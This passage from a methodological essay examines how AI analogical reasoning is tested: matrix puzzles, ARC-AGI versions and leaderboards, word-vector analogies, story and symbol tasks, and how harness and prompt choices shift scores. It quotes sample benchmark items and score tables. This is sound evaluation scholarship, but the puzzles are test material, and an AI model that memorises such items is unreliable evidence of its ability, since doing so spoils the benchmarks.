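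Camposampiero and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, on 500 puzzles of each kind. They compared the results with earlier ones for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, which answered almost immediately. All figures below are percentages. "Arithmetic" means the share of attributes under the arithmetic rule that the model got right.

| Model | Prompts per puzzle | I-RAVEN, whole puzzle | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X, whole puzzle | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic |
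|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 74.8 | 27.2 | 74.0 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 1 | 86.6 | 74.4 | 81.0 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

GPT-4 scored 93.2 per cent with help from the testers, who gave it each attribute in a separate prompt, asked seven times and took a majority vote, which makes 21 prompts for three attributes. When the prompt contained all the attributes together, its score fell to 74.8 per cent. Splitting a panel into attributes is part of solving a matrix, and the testers had done this for GPT-4, while the reasoning models had to do it themselves.

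The two types of model did different tasks on the long puzzles, so the arithmetic column is not a like-for-like comparison, although it seems to show a huge gap between them and Camposampiero and colleagues present it that way. In a longer paper on the same experiments, *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) explain that models in the earlier study wrote the missing panel, while the reasoning models chose from a list of eight. They had a good reason to change the task, because reasoning models sometimes found relations that held in the matrix but weren't among the official rules, such as relations between the binary codes of the numbers. A list steers the models back to the answer the designers intended.

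The list also raises the score a model can get by guessing. Half of the candidates have the right value for any given attribute, so guessing gets an arithmetic attribute right 50 per cent of the time. A model that has to write a number between 0 and 999 will almost never guess it correctly. The reasoning models' 61 and 66 per cent should therefore be compared with 50 per cent, and GPT-4's 8 per cent with roughly zero. The reasoning models may well be better at these sums, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

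Whole-puzzle scores need the same care. Imagine a solver that applies the other three rules perfectly and tosses a coin whenever the arithmetic rule comes up. Shape never follows that rule. If the generator draws one of the four rules independently for each of the other two attributes, the solver gets each of them right with probability

3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 7/8

and the whole puzzle with probability (7/8)², or about 77 per cent. GPT-4 and Llama 3 sit at or slightly below that level, and o3-mini and R1 a few points above it. So a score of about 80 per cent on the long puzzles is decent evidence that a model can find constants, steady steps and rotating values in long rows. It is hardly evidence about the arithmetic rule at all, and 12.5 per cent is the wrong thing to compare it with.

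Camposampiero and colleagues then added two kinds of noise to imitate a vision system whose output includes irrelevant details and uncertain values. First, they added up to ten attributes with random values to each panel. With all ten, only three of the thirteen numbers mattered. Second, they replaced each value with three neighbouring values and a probability for each, for example 916 with probability 0.21, 917 with 0.53 and 918 with 0.26.

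| Whole-puzzle accuracy on I-RAVEN-X, per cent | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Uncertain values | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

Each kind of noise alone lowered the models' accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, but both together brought it close to the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. The puzzles still contained the information needed to solve them. The true value always had a probability above one half, so choosing the most likely of the three values always recovers the original number, and the random attributes almost never fit a rule.

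A program called ARLC, which combines a neural network's style of learning with explicit rules and exists to solve these matrices, dropped only from 98.6 per cent on plain I-RAVEN to 88.0 per cent on the noisy version. For each attribute it estimates the probability *p* of every available rule and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

which is near zero when one rule clearly fits and largest when all fit equally badly. ARLC divides each attribute's contribution to the final choice by H. Random attributes fit no rule, get a high H and hardly count.

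That comparison shows that the noisy puzzles can be solved, but it is less useful for judging the language models, because ARLC's designers knew that every matrix follows one of a few rules and built the program around them. I also would not read the drop to 17 per cent as a failure of relational mapping.

Filtering thirteen blurred numbers per panel is a side demand of the kind Millière and Rathkopf warn about. Part of o3-mini's drop may also come from running out of tokens (word fragments). It used about 18,500 per noisy puzzle on average, under a limit of 25,000, and the scoring program counted a missing answer as a choice of the first candidate. R1 wrote far less and failed almost as badly, so the limit can't be the only cause. All four language models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

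### ARC-AGI: drawing the answer

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He defined general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and he wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for, each with its own logic.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task has at least two demonstrations, usually about three, and each demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then receives a new input and has two attempts to draw its output.

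A simple task in this style might show a blue square above a grey line in the input and resting on the line in the output. In the next demonstration, a red L-shape drops in the same way. The test input contains a green cross, and the solver should draw the cross resting on the line. Because colour and shape differ between the demonstrations, the solver can infer that neither matters. Letter-string puzzles usually give a single example, which is why ijl and ijd are both defensible answers. A second demonstration rules out many unwanted readings, though rarely all of them.

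The guessing baseline that caused so much trouble with matrices is practically zero for grid puzzles, because even a 10 by 10 grid can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. A wrong rule can still occasionally produce the right grid, and researchers have examined this possibility with a related collection called ConceptARC.

The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together, simple counting, and basic spatial ideas such as inside and outside. Children have most of this knowledge before age four. A set of 400 public training tasks covers all the core knowledge that solvers will need.

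The scores that matter come from tasks outside the public set. Version 2 has two such sets, one semi-private and one private, with 120 tasks each. Companies' models are tested on the semi-private set over the internet, so the models' operators could in principle have seen the tasks. Contest entries are tested offline on the private set, which Chollet and colleagues consider free from leakage, at least in theory.

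Each version has had a somewhat different purpose:

- ARC-AGI-1 (2019) tests whether a solver can infer a new rule from a few examples. Two people who tried its private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.
- ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but removes many tasks that near-trivial methods could solve, and spreads difficulty more widely, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) sets out. At least two members of the public solved every task. Between two and ten people tried each one, so this doesn't mean that an average person would score 100 per cent.
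- ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces grids with small interactive games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of them, without instructions, rules or stated goals, and scores on them depend heavily on the harness.

Only the first two versions test analogy in the way the letter-string problems do. The third also tests exploration, planning and memory, so a failure on it could come from any of these.

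### Scores on versions 1 and 2

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, publishes scores for commercial models. These are from ARC Prize's *Results*, as they stood on 20 November 2026:

| Model | Version 1, per cent | Version 2, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 |
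| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5 | 10.3 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7 | 1.9 |

Ten models since June have scored exactly 98.5 per cent on version 1, so the test can no longer rank the best systems, though it can still rank small ones. Version 2 also stopped being able to rank the best systems very quickly. In December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent, and a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers reached 54 per cent at about $30 a task.

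The yearly contest is separate, and its entries run offline on a tight budget. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. In 2025 the winning team scored 24.03 per cent on the private set of version 2. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25 per cent. Three other teams passed 85 per cent, the target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Since nobody can look up the private tasks and the entries run offline, recall of the test items is very unlikely to explain these scores.

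Familiarity with the type of puzzle is harder to exclude. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. These are ARC's colours for those numbers, but the prompt used only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC in training. Hidden tasks protect a test against memorised answers, but much less against practice on thousands of similar tasks. ARC Prize thinks such practice is helping models on both versions, but says it can't tell how much or whether developers intend it.

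Such practice doesn't weaken the claim that GPT-6.2 can solve new ARC puzzles, but the broader claim that it can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples, whatever the material, needs evidence from puzzles that look nothing like ARC.

### Very different routes to a score

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer who writes under the name mvakde, takes almost the opposite approach to the large companies. The system is a small transformer, the same general kind of network as a language model, but it is not trained on any text. It starts from random settings and learns only from grid puzzles, including the demonstrations of the puzzles it is about to solve, which is called test-time training. Its training never includes the outputs it has to predict. After an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, at a total cost of 67 cents, it solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation tasks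 of version 1. It scored 7 per cent on version 2.

Removing parts of the system showed what its score depended on. Accuracy fell to 20 per cent when the network trained on each puzzle separately, so more than half of its success depended on learning things from one puzzle that helped with another. Accuracy fell to 24 per cent without a separate learned code for each puzzle, and also when the network received each cell's position as a place in one long line instead of in three dimensions. The network also trained on recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies of the puzzles. Through these copies, it was taught that colour and direction often don't matter, which a person would have to infer. mvakde dislikes having used them for much the same reason.

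Critics objected that the network trains on all the test puzzles together, while a person sees them one at a time. mvakde concedes this. Critics also objected that the answers to the public tasks are on the internet. This is a serious problem for a language model, but not for a network trained without internet data.

Other small systems get comparable results by adapting to the test. N8python, in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, reports that a network with 50 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, solved 9 per cent of the same public tasks without adapting. With test-time training, and answers pooled from 128 altered copies of each puzzle, it solved 47.75 per cent. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It fits a network of 76,000 parameters by looking for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, and solves 20 per cent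 of the version 1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per task.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that turn the demonstration inputs into their outputs, with help from hand-written detectors for core knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public tasks of version 2, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent each.

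| System | What it has before the test | What it does with a puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Large reasoning model | Training on vast amounts of text, probably including ARC-like puzzles | Writes out intermediate steps, then the grid |
| mvakde's transformer | Public puzzles, with altered copies | Learns from all the demonstrations together, then predicts the grid |
| CompressARC | A network design, but no training | Fits a new network to that puzzle alone |
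| AlexNot | Hand-written detectors and a search method | Searches for a short program that fits the demonstrations |

These systems took different test sets, so their scores can't be used to rank them. But their results make it very hard to infer a particular process from an ARC score. CompressARC has never seen a published solution, so it can't be recalling one, but that is no reason to think that GPT-6.2 works the same way. Even two systems with the same score might solve different puzzles, so a tester who wants to compare them should publish results for each task.

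AlexNot is useful for studying process because its answer comes with a program that a person can read and try on new grids. Most ARC scores are based only on the finished grid. In Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1967, the answer is the rule itself. The solver sees six pictures on one side and six on the other, and has to say what distinguishes them, such as closed shapes on the left and open shapes on the right. Hofstadter admired these puzzles and added 56 of his own. They are hard to mark because many rules may separate the same twelve pictures, and the solver has to guess which one the designer meant.

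## Choosing a task: word and story analogies

Word analogies involve meaning, which letter and grid tasks leave out. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to ...?" Adults apply the relation "kept in" and answer "chicken coop", while young children often answer "egg", which they associate with chickens. Both answers require knowledge of farms, but only "chicken coop" requires an analogy. When the material is meaningful, a tester always has to ask whether the solver used the relation or an association.

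### King minus man plus woman

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe calculate these lists from large bodies of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. If a word is a point in space, a relation between two words can be the step from one point to the other. The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this in 1973, long before word2vec. For an analogy "A is to B as C is to D", the four points should form a parallelogram:

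D ≈ B − A + C

Suppose each word has only two numbers: man is (1, 1), woman (1, 2), king (4, 1) and queen (4, 2). To find what is to king as woman is to man, calculate

king − man + woman = (4 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 2) = (4, 2)

which is exactly queen. Real vectors often have 300 numbers, and the sum almost never lands on a word. The program therefore chooses the word whose vector points in the most similar direction, which it measures by the cosine of the angle between them. When word2vec appeared in 2013, successes of this kind persuaded many researchers that relations such as "female counterpart of" exist in the vectors as consistent steps.

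Most of those researchers had removed the three given words from the list of possible answers. When Linzen (2016) put them back, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the closest word was C in 93 per cent of cases and B in another 5 per cent, so king minus man plus woman usually gives king.

The exclusion can produce a right answer without any shared relation, as an invented example shows. The question is "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?" The step from banana to bananas is (0.2, 0), and adding it to dog, at (5, 1), gives (5.2, 1).

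| Word | Vector | Angle from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 1) | 0.4° |
| dogs | (5, 2) | 10.9° |
| cat | (4, 3) | 26.0° |
| bananas | (1.2, 5) | 65.6° |
| banana | (1, 5) | 67.8° |

Once the program excludes "dog", it returns the correct answer, "dogs", because "dogs" is the nearest neighbour of "dog". The vectors contain no common plural relation, since the step from dog to dogs is (0, 1), at right angles to the step from banana to bananas.

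Linzen found that naming the nearest neighbour of C, without looking at A or B, solved 70 per cent of the plural questions in a standard test set. Subtracting the step instead of adding it still solved 45 per cent. Plurals were the extreme case. Across all 14 categories, the full method averaged 60 per cent and the nearest neighbour about 24 per cent, so the relation usually did contribute something.

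Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, extended the check to 98,000 questions about 40 relations. The method worked best when the answer was close to C, and got worse as the distance grew. They also noticed that the exclusion makes some questions impossible. For example, the correct answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the program isn't allowed to give.

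Linzen concedes that a person wouldn't answer "king" either, but in these programs a rule written by the researcher rejects that answer, so avoiding it shouldn't count in the vectors' favour. Researchers can easily address this by reporting the nearest-neighbour score next to the main one. It also helps to choose relations worth testing. Petersen and colleagues point out that anyone who sees "try, trying" can complete "zoop" with "zooping" without knowing what zoop means.

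### New support for the parallelogram

The parallelogram might describe what makes an answer good even if it fails as a method of finding answers, but the evidence for this was mixed. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) found that the parallelogram matched people's judgements better for some kinds of relation than for others. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found that the words people produce are easier to predict from their similarity to C than from the parallelogram.

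Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* that the weakness lay in people's answers. They gave the 846 problems from the 2020 study to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per problem from each model. They then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies, some from people and some from models, on a scale from 1 to 7.

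Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people did, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. Given "novice is to inexperience as child is to ...", for example, models produced "immaturity" and most people answered "youth". The models came out ahead because people's weaker answers lowered their average. People's most common answer to a problem made up 64 per cent of their responses, compared with 85 per cent for the models, partly because the settings for some models cut off unlikely words. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was rated higher than people, and two were rated slightly lower.

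They also used GloVe vectors to measure how nearly parallel the step from C to D was to the step from A to B for each answer. This measure avoids Linzen's problem because it doesn't depend on which word is nearest. Models' ratings exceeded people's by more on problems where their answers were more parallel. The models' advantage was smaller where their answers were more similar to C, whereas the nearest-neighbour explanation predicts it would be larger.

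These effects are real but small. Even after the researchers adjusted GloVe to fit parallelograms better, its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The study also gives little support to the claim that language models use parallelograms to find analogies. When Liu and colleagues took word vectors from inside four of the models, parallelograms in those vectors predicted the ratings much less well than parallelograms in GloVe did. So people seem to prefer analogies that are roughly parallelograms, but the models may well find those analogies in some other way.

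The study also shows how hard it is to mark answers that solvers come up with themselves. Asked to complete "diary is to person as biography is to ...", people answered "author", the person who writes the biography, and models answered "subject", the person it is about. Using an answer key would have meant marking one of these wrong.

### Multiple-choice word analogies

The SAT, an American university entrance exam, used to avoid this difficulty by listing the options. A question in its style might pair "thermometer : temperature" with the options "oven : heat", "fever : illness", "winter : snow", "mercury : metal" and "clock : time". The first four are loosely associated with temperature, but only the clock measures something, as a thermometer does. In 2003 Peter Turney and colleagues collected 374 real questions, which became a standard test. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical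 to Relational*, found that GPT-4 scored far above the human average on them. The questions have also been available for two decades, so a model could easily be recalling the answers.

Das and Balke then built a harder test of 1,210 questions, in which every option is defensible. One question gives "Washington : United States" and four other capitals with their countries: Seoul, Moroni, Kingstown and Ottawa. They marked each question with three different keys:

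- Ranked relations: GPT-4.1 listed the relations in each pair from Wikipedia sentences and ranked their importance. For every relation that an option shares with the given pair, the key multiplies the two importance scores, then adds up the products.
- Similar contexts: the key compares Wikipedia sentences that mention both members of a pair.
- Typicality: the key uses word vectors to find the option closest to the given pair and its main relation.

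| Per cent agreement with each key (guessing gives 25) | Ranked relations | Similar contexts | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 48.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Das and Balke conclude that the models rely on typical examples and associations instead of matching relations in detail. Their results show which key the models' choices resemble, but it is much less certain that the first key identifies the best analogy. For the Washington question, the first key's answer is Seoul, while GPT-4.1 picks Ottawa. Washington and Ottawa are both capitals that are not their country's largest city, whereas Seoul is South Korea's largest, so a careful person could easily prefer Ottawa on relational grounds. The key doesn't account for this similarity because it counts only relations that hold. It also favours pairs for which GPT-4.1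 happened to list many relations.

Das and Balke compared the importance rankings with those of seven experts and found good agreement (0.79), but only for 12 pairs, all of them countries and capitals. Explaining the first key to GPT-4.1 and listing the relations of the given pair raised its score by barely one point, so being unaware of the criterion doesn't fully explain the model's errors. Das and Balke report no human scores on the questions themselves, so we can't tell whether people would do any better.

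### The mule and the pears

Stories can include a chain of causes, which word pairs lack. Gentner and colleagues wrote a set of stories in the 1990s to study how people judge analogies, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 18 problems from that set. Lewis and Mitchell print one of the problems in full.

In the source story, Julius the mule sees some pears on a window sill. He thinks they look rotten and wants to get some to find out if he is right. They are too high, hunger has left him too weak to jump, and he is disappointed. Two candidate stories follow, both about a girl named Cindy who sees some records in a shop:

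| | Julius | Cindy, story A | Cindy, story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Thinks the pears are rotten | Thinks the records are bad | Wants the records |
| Then | Wants some, to check | Wants to buy them, to check | Can't afford them |
| Then | Can't reach them | Can't afford them | Gets over her disappointment |
| Last | Is disappointed | Is disappointed | Decides they are probably boring |

Story A is the right answer. In Julius's story and in story A, a low opinion leads to the wish. In story B, the failure to get the records leads to the low opinion. The design is good because both candidates contain a girl, a shop, some records and a high price, so a solver that compares only objects has no reason to prefer either. A solver that relies on memory may wrongly choose story B, because the hungry animal under fruit it can't reach in Julius's story recalls Aesop's fable of the fox and the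 grapes, and story B has the fable's plot.

Lewis and Mitchell still found a flaw. Without its irrelevant last sentence, about Julius dreaming of pears, the Julius story has six sentences, and they match the six sentences of story A one by one. "These pears seem to be rotten" corresponds to "These records look really bad", and the next sentence in each story gives the plan to check. Story B has five sentences in a different order. Many of the 18 problems had this pattern, so a solver could find the right story by lining up sentences.

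They rewrote each right answer to remove the match. Cindy's six sentences became three. They then tested people and GPT-4 on both versions:

| Correct answers | Original stories | Right answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78 per cent (564 of 720) | 70 per cent (503 of 720) |
| GPT-4 | 86 per cent (31 of 36) | 72 per cent (26 of 36) |

GPT-4's score fell more than people's did, but its drop amounts to five answers, and Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Unlike people, GPT-4 was also more accurate when the right story came first. People's scores may have dropped because they used the matching sentences too, or because the rewriting damaged the analogy. The short version, for example, conveys Cindy's disappointment only with the word "sadly". A better rewriting would keep every cause and effect and change the order and length of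 the sentences, ideally in both candidate stories.

### ARN: when the wrong story looks right

Gentner's candidates look equally unlike the source, but in *ARN* (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives; Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023), surface similarity can favor the candidate with the wrong structure. *ARN* starts from a collection of short stories that each illustrate a proverb. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same one. Each of the 1,096 problems has a source story, an analogous story and a distractor that illustrates a different proverb.

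A story is "near" if it resembles the source in features such as characters, actions and places, and "far" if it does not. For example, a source story could illustrate "no pain, no gain" with a runner who trains through a hard winter and wins a marathon. A far analogy might be about a student who passes an exam after months of work, and a near distractor might be about a runner who boasts and loses. The table shows accuracy as a percentage, with 50% expected from guessing.

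| | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| UnifiedQA-11B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 74.6 |
| Similarity program | 84.3 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 |

The similarity program, SBERT, turns each story into a vector and picks the closer one. It is almost always wrong in the last column, as the designers intended. GPT-4's 29 per cent in that column is far more informative than a score near 50 would be, because it means the model chose the lookalike story most of the time.

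The similarity program's score also shows that the third column isn't balanced. It would be about 50 per cent, not 12.6, if both candidates were equally unlike the source. The imbalance probably arose because Sourati and colleagues chose, from the stories that shared the source's proverb, the least similar one as the far analogy. GPT-4's 57 per cent in that column looks somewhat better given that the wrong story usually resembled the source more on the surface.

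UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained to answer questions, beat GPT-4 on the hardest problems but did poorly on the easy ones. A solver that always chose the less similar story would score about 99 per cent on the hardest problems and 16 per cent on the easiest. A report should therefore include scores on the easy problems as well as the hard ones.

A high score on ARN would show that a solver sees the theme two stories share, but it wouldn't establish relational mapping. The solver can work out the moral of each story and compare the morals without matching the runner to the student or the race to the exam. Comparisons with people are also limited, because the human scores come from two research assistants who answered 120 questions.

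The GPT models' accuracy on far analogies rose by up to 30 points when they were shown solved examples that first identified each story's proverb. The models could evidently find the theme much more often than their choices without those examples suggested.

### From word meanings to symbols

Musker and colleagues designed tasks in which the solver can't use surface similarity, because the source consists of words and the target of symbols. In the basic version, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because a rectangle is a stretched square, an oval is a stretched circle, and stretching a shape corresponds to changing capitals to lowercase.

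GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B did about as well as people on these problems. But a solver can find the pattern from the symbols alone. When the researchers deleted the words, people and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90 per cent of the time, and Claude 3 did so about 80 per cent of the time. Success in the basic version therefore doesn't show that a solver used the words.

Another version closes this gap. The solver sees, in mixed order:

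- pants: H # H
- glove: X # X
- torso: V
- foot: Z
- head: M
- shirt: V # V
- hat: ?

A shirt covers the torso, and its symbols are the torso's letter on both sides of a #. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who ignored the words would have four equally reasonable answers (H, X, Z # Z and M # M) and would be right a quarter of the time. People and Claude 3 scored about 70 per cent. GPT-4 and Llama-405B had matched people on the basic version but fell to about 35 per cent here, not far above the 25 per cent expected from ignoring the words.

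A second group of tasks depends on properties of single words. For example, "horse" is paired with four stars, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and stars mean mammals, so "human" gets two stars. The solver has to pick out the two relevant facts from everything it knows about each animal. With the Structure-Mapping Engine, the person who wrote the input did this step. Claude 3 matched people in all four versions of this task. GPT-4 did well when the symbols depended on categories such as male and female but badly when it had to produce a certain number of them, which Musker and colleagues attribute to trouble with counting.

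The models differed most clearly from people when the researchers replaced the words in the basic task with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace". People mostly ignored the unrelated words, and their scores fell by about 15 points. Scores for Claude 3 and GPT-4 fell by 40 to 60 points, even though both could solve the puzzles with no words present. The human figure is rough because only 14 people took the two versions with unrelated words, but the gap is large.

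### Which tasks still separate models from people

| Task | Latest comparison with people | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Completing word analogies | Models from 2025 slightly ahead on average | Comparing the whole spread of answers |
| SAT questions | GPT-4 far ahead | Checking small models |
| Das and Balke's questions | None | Finding out what kind of similarity a model favours |
| Gentner's stories | GPT-4 slightly ahead, or level after rewriting | A pattern for new stories about cause and effect |
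| ARN | GPT-4 far behind on far analogies | Detecting reliance on surface similarity |
| Musker and colleagues' tasks | Claude 3 level on most, behind with unrelated words | Checking that a solver uses meaning, and drops it when it is no help |

Only the last two tasks showed a large gap, in models from 2024 or earlier, and it may have closed since. Worked examples with intermediate steps recovered much of the performance GPT-4 lost on ARN, so reasoning models may do better there. But the language models in *When Models Know More Than They Say* still had a similar weakness in 2026. These results can't establish whether another model has the gap, so that model would need to be tested.

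For a new test, stories built on Gentner's plan are probably the best choice, since they hold the objects constant and make the answer depend on what causes what. The tester should write many more than 18, vary the sentences independently of the plot, and run a similarity program on the candidates before giving them to any model. If that program scores well above chance, the tester should rewrite the stories. Like most tests, this one would still leave out retrieval. Researchers can also use such materials to study process, as Lee, Song and colleagues do in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, which uses word and story analogies to examine how models represent relations internally.

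## Running the test, scoring it and comparing with people

Two testers can give the same puzzles to the same model and report very different scores. One may word the prompt differently, let the model think for longer, let it keep notes or accept more of its answers as correct. Because the model is the same, the difference in scores is not evidence of how well it reasons by analogy. A tester should make these choices before seeing any results and report them with the score.

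### What goes into the prompt

Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompts for their letter puzzles. The first resembled the instructions that people received and included a solved example, the second was a shorter version of the first, and the third just printed the alphabet and invited the model to complete the pattern. They used the third because it worked best for all three GPT models. It is surprising that the solved example didn't help more, because solved examples had helped GPT models so much on ARN's far analogies. It makes sense to try several prompts because their effects are hard to predict.

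If a tester tries three prompts and reports the best score, that score will be slightly too high, because the best prompt is ahead partly by luck. A tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on practice puzzles and then scoring the model on new ones. How much a generous prompt matters also depends on the claim. Lewis and Mitchell argued that the models were weaker than people, so giving the models their best prompt strengthened the argument. A prompt that reveals part of the rule is a bigger problem for a tester who wants to show that a model is strong.

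Their matrix prompt asked for only the answer, as briefly as possible, and on letter puzzles they cut off each reply at its first closing bracket. The models therefore couldn't write out intermediate steps, while people could think before they typed. This suited the test's purpose, because Webb, Holyoak and Lu's claim was about immediate answers. But a score from such a test is weak evidence of how the same model would do if it could write out its steps.

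Giving an AI system tools can change the task. Webb and colleagues later let GPT-4 run code to solve letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 converted the letters to position numbers, did arithmetic on them and converted the results back to letters. It matched or beat people on several types of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell object that letter puzzles were never meant to involve arithmetic. The score is sound evidence that GPT-4 can solve these puzzles with a code tool, but a claim about GPT-4 alone would need a separate test.

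### One model, two harnesses

Memory can matter even more than the prompt. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC-AGI series, because ARC Prize ran the same model on it with two harnesses.

The test in ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of 135 small games with no stated rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. Each game has several levels that get harder, and the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that its whole reply will still be available on the next turn.

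With ARC Prize's standard harness, these replies are the model's only record of its own thinking, so any private reasoning it leaves out of them is lost by the next move. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting its oldest part.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the results on the 55 semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

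| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, per cent | Provider Adapter, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Most people quote the best score in each column, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. More thinking generally helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, so results from one harness don't show how much thinking matters in the other. With the Provider Adapter, Astra with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness. The small differences within the last column probably mean nothing, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. A single run also can't show whether the odd dip at low effort was chance.

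These percentages are not shares of games won. If people need *h* moves for a level and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level, and zero if it never finishes. A model that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level is worth a third of the total. A score of 62.7 per cent could therefore come from a model that finishes every level with about 26 per cent more moves than people need. It could also come from a model that plays perfectly and gets stuck near the end of most games. Those are very different abilities, and a tester should report the share of levels completed separately.

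OpenAI had raised the memory problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI's researchers looked through the games and saw the model trying to work out each game from scratch on every turn, because the harness had discarded its private reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

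OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, and the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect in the same direction.

### Which harness is the fair one?

ARC Prize based its original case against special harnesses on an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another, it scored 0 with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves. Such scores partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

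That is a good argument against harnesses that contain advice about the games, but not against retained reasoning, which contains no such advice. OpenAI points out that its models train with these settings and its products use them, so switching them off tests a system nobody would choose to use. ARC Prize can still argue that the standard harness makes comparison simple, because every company's model gets the same interface, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to manage with its own visible notes.

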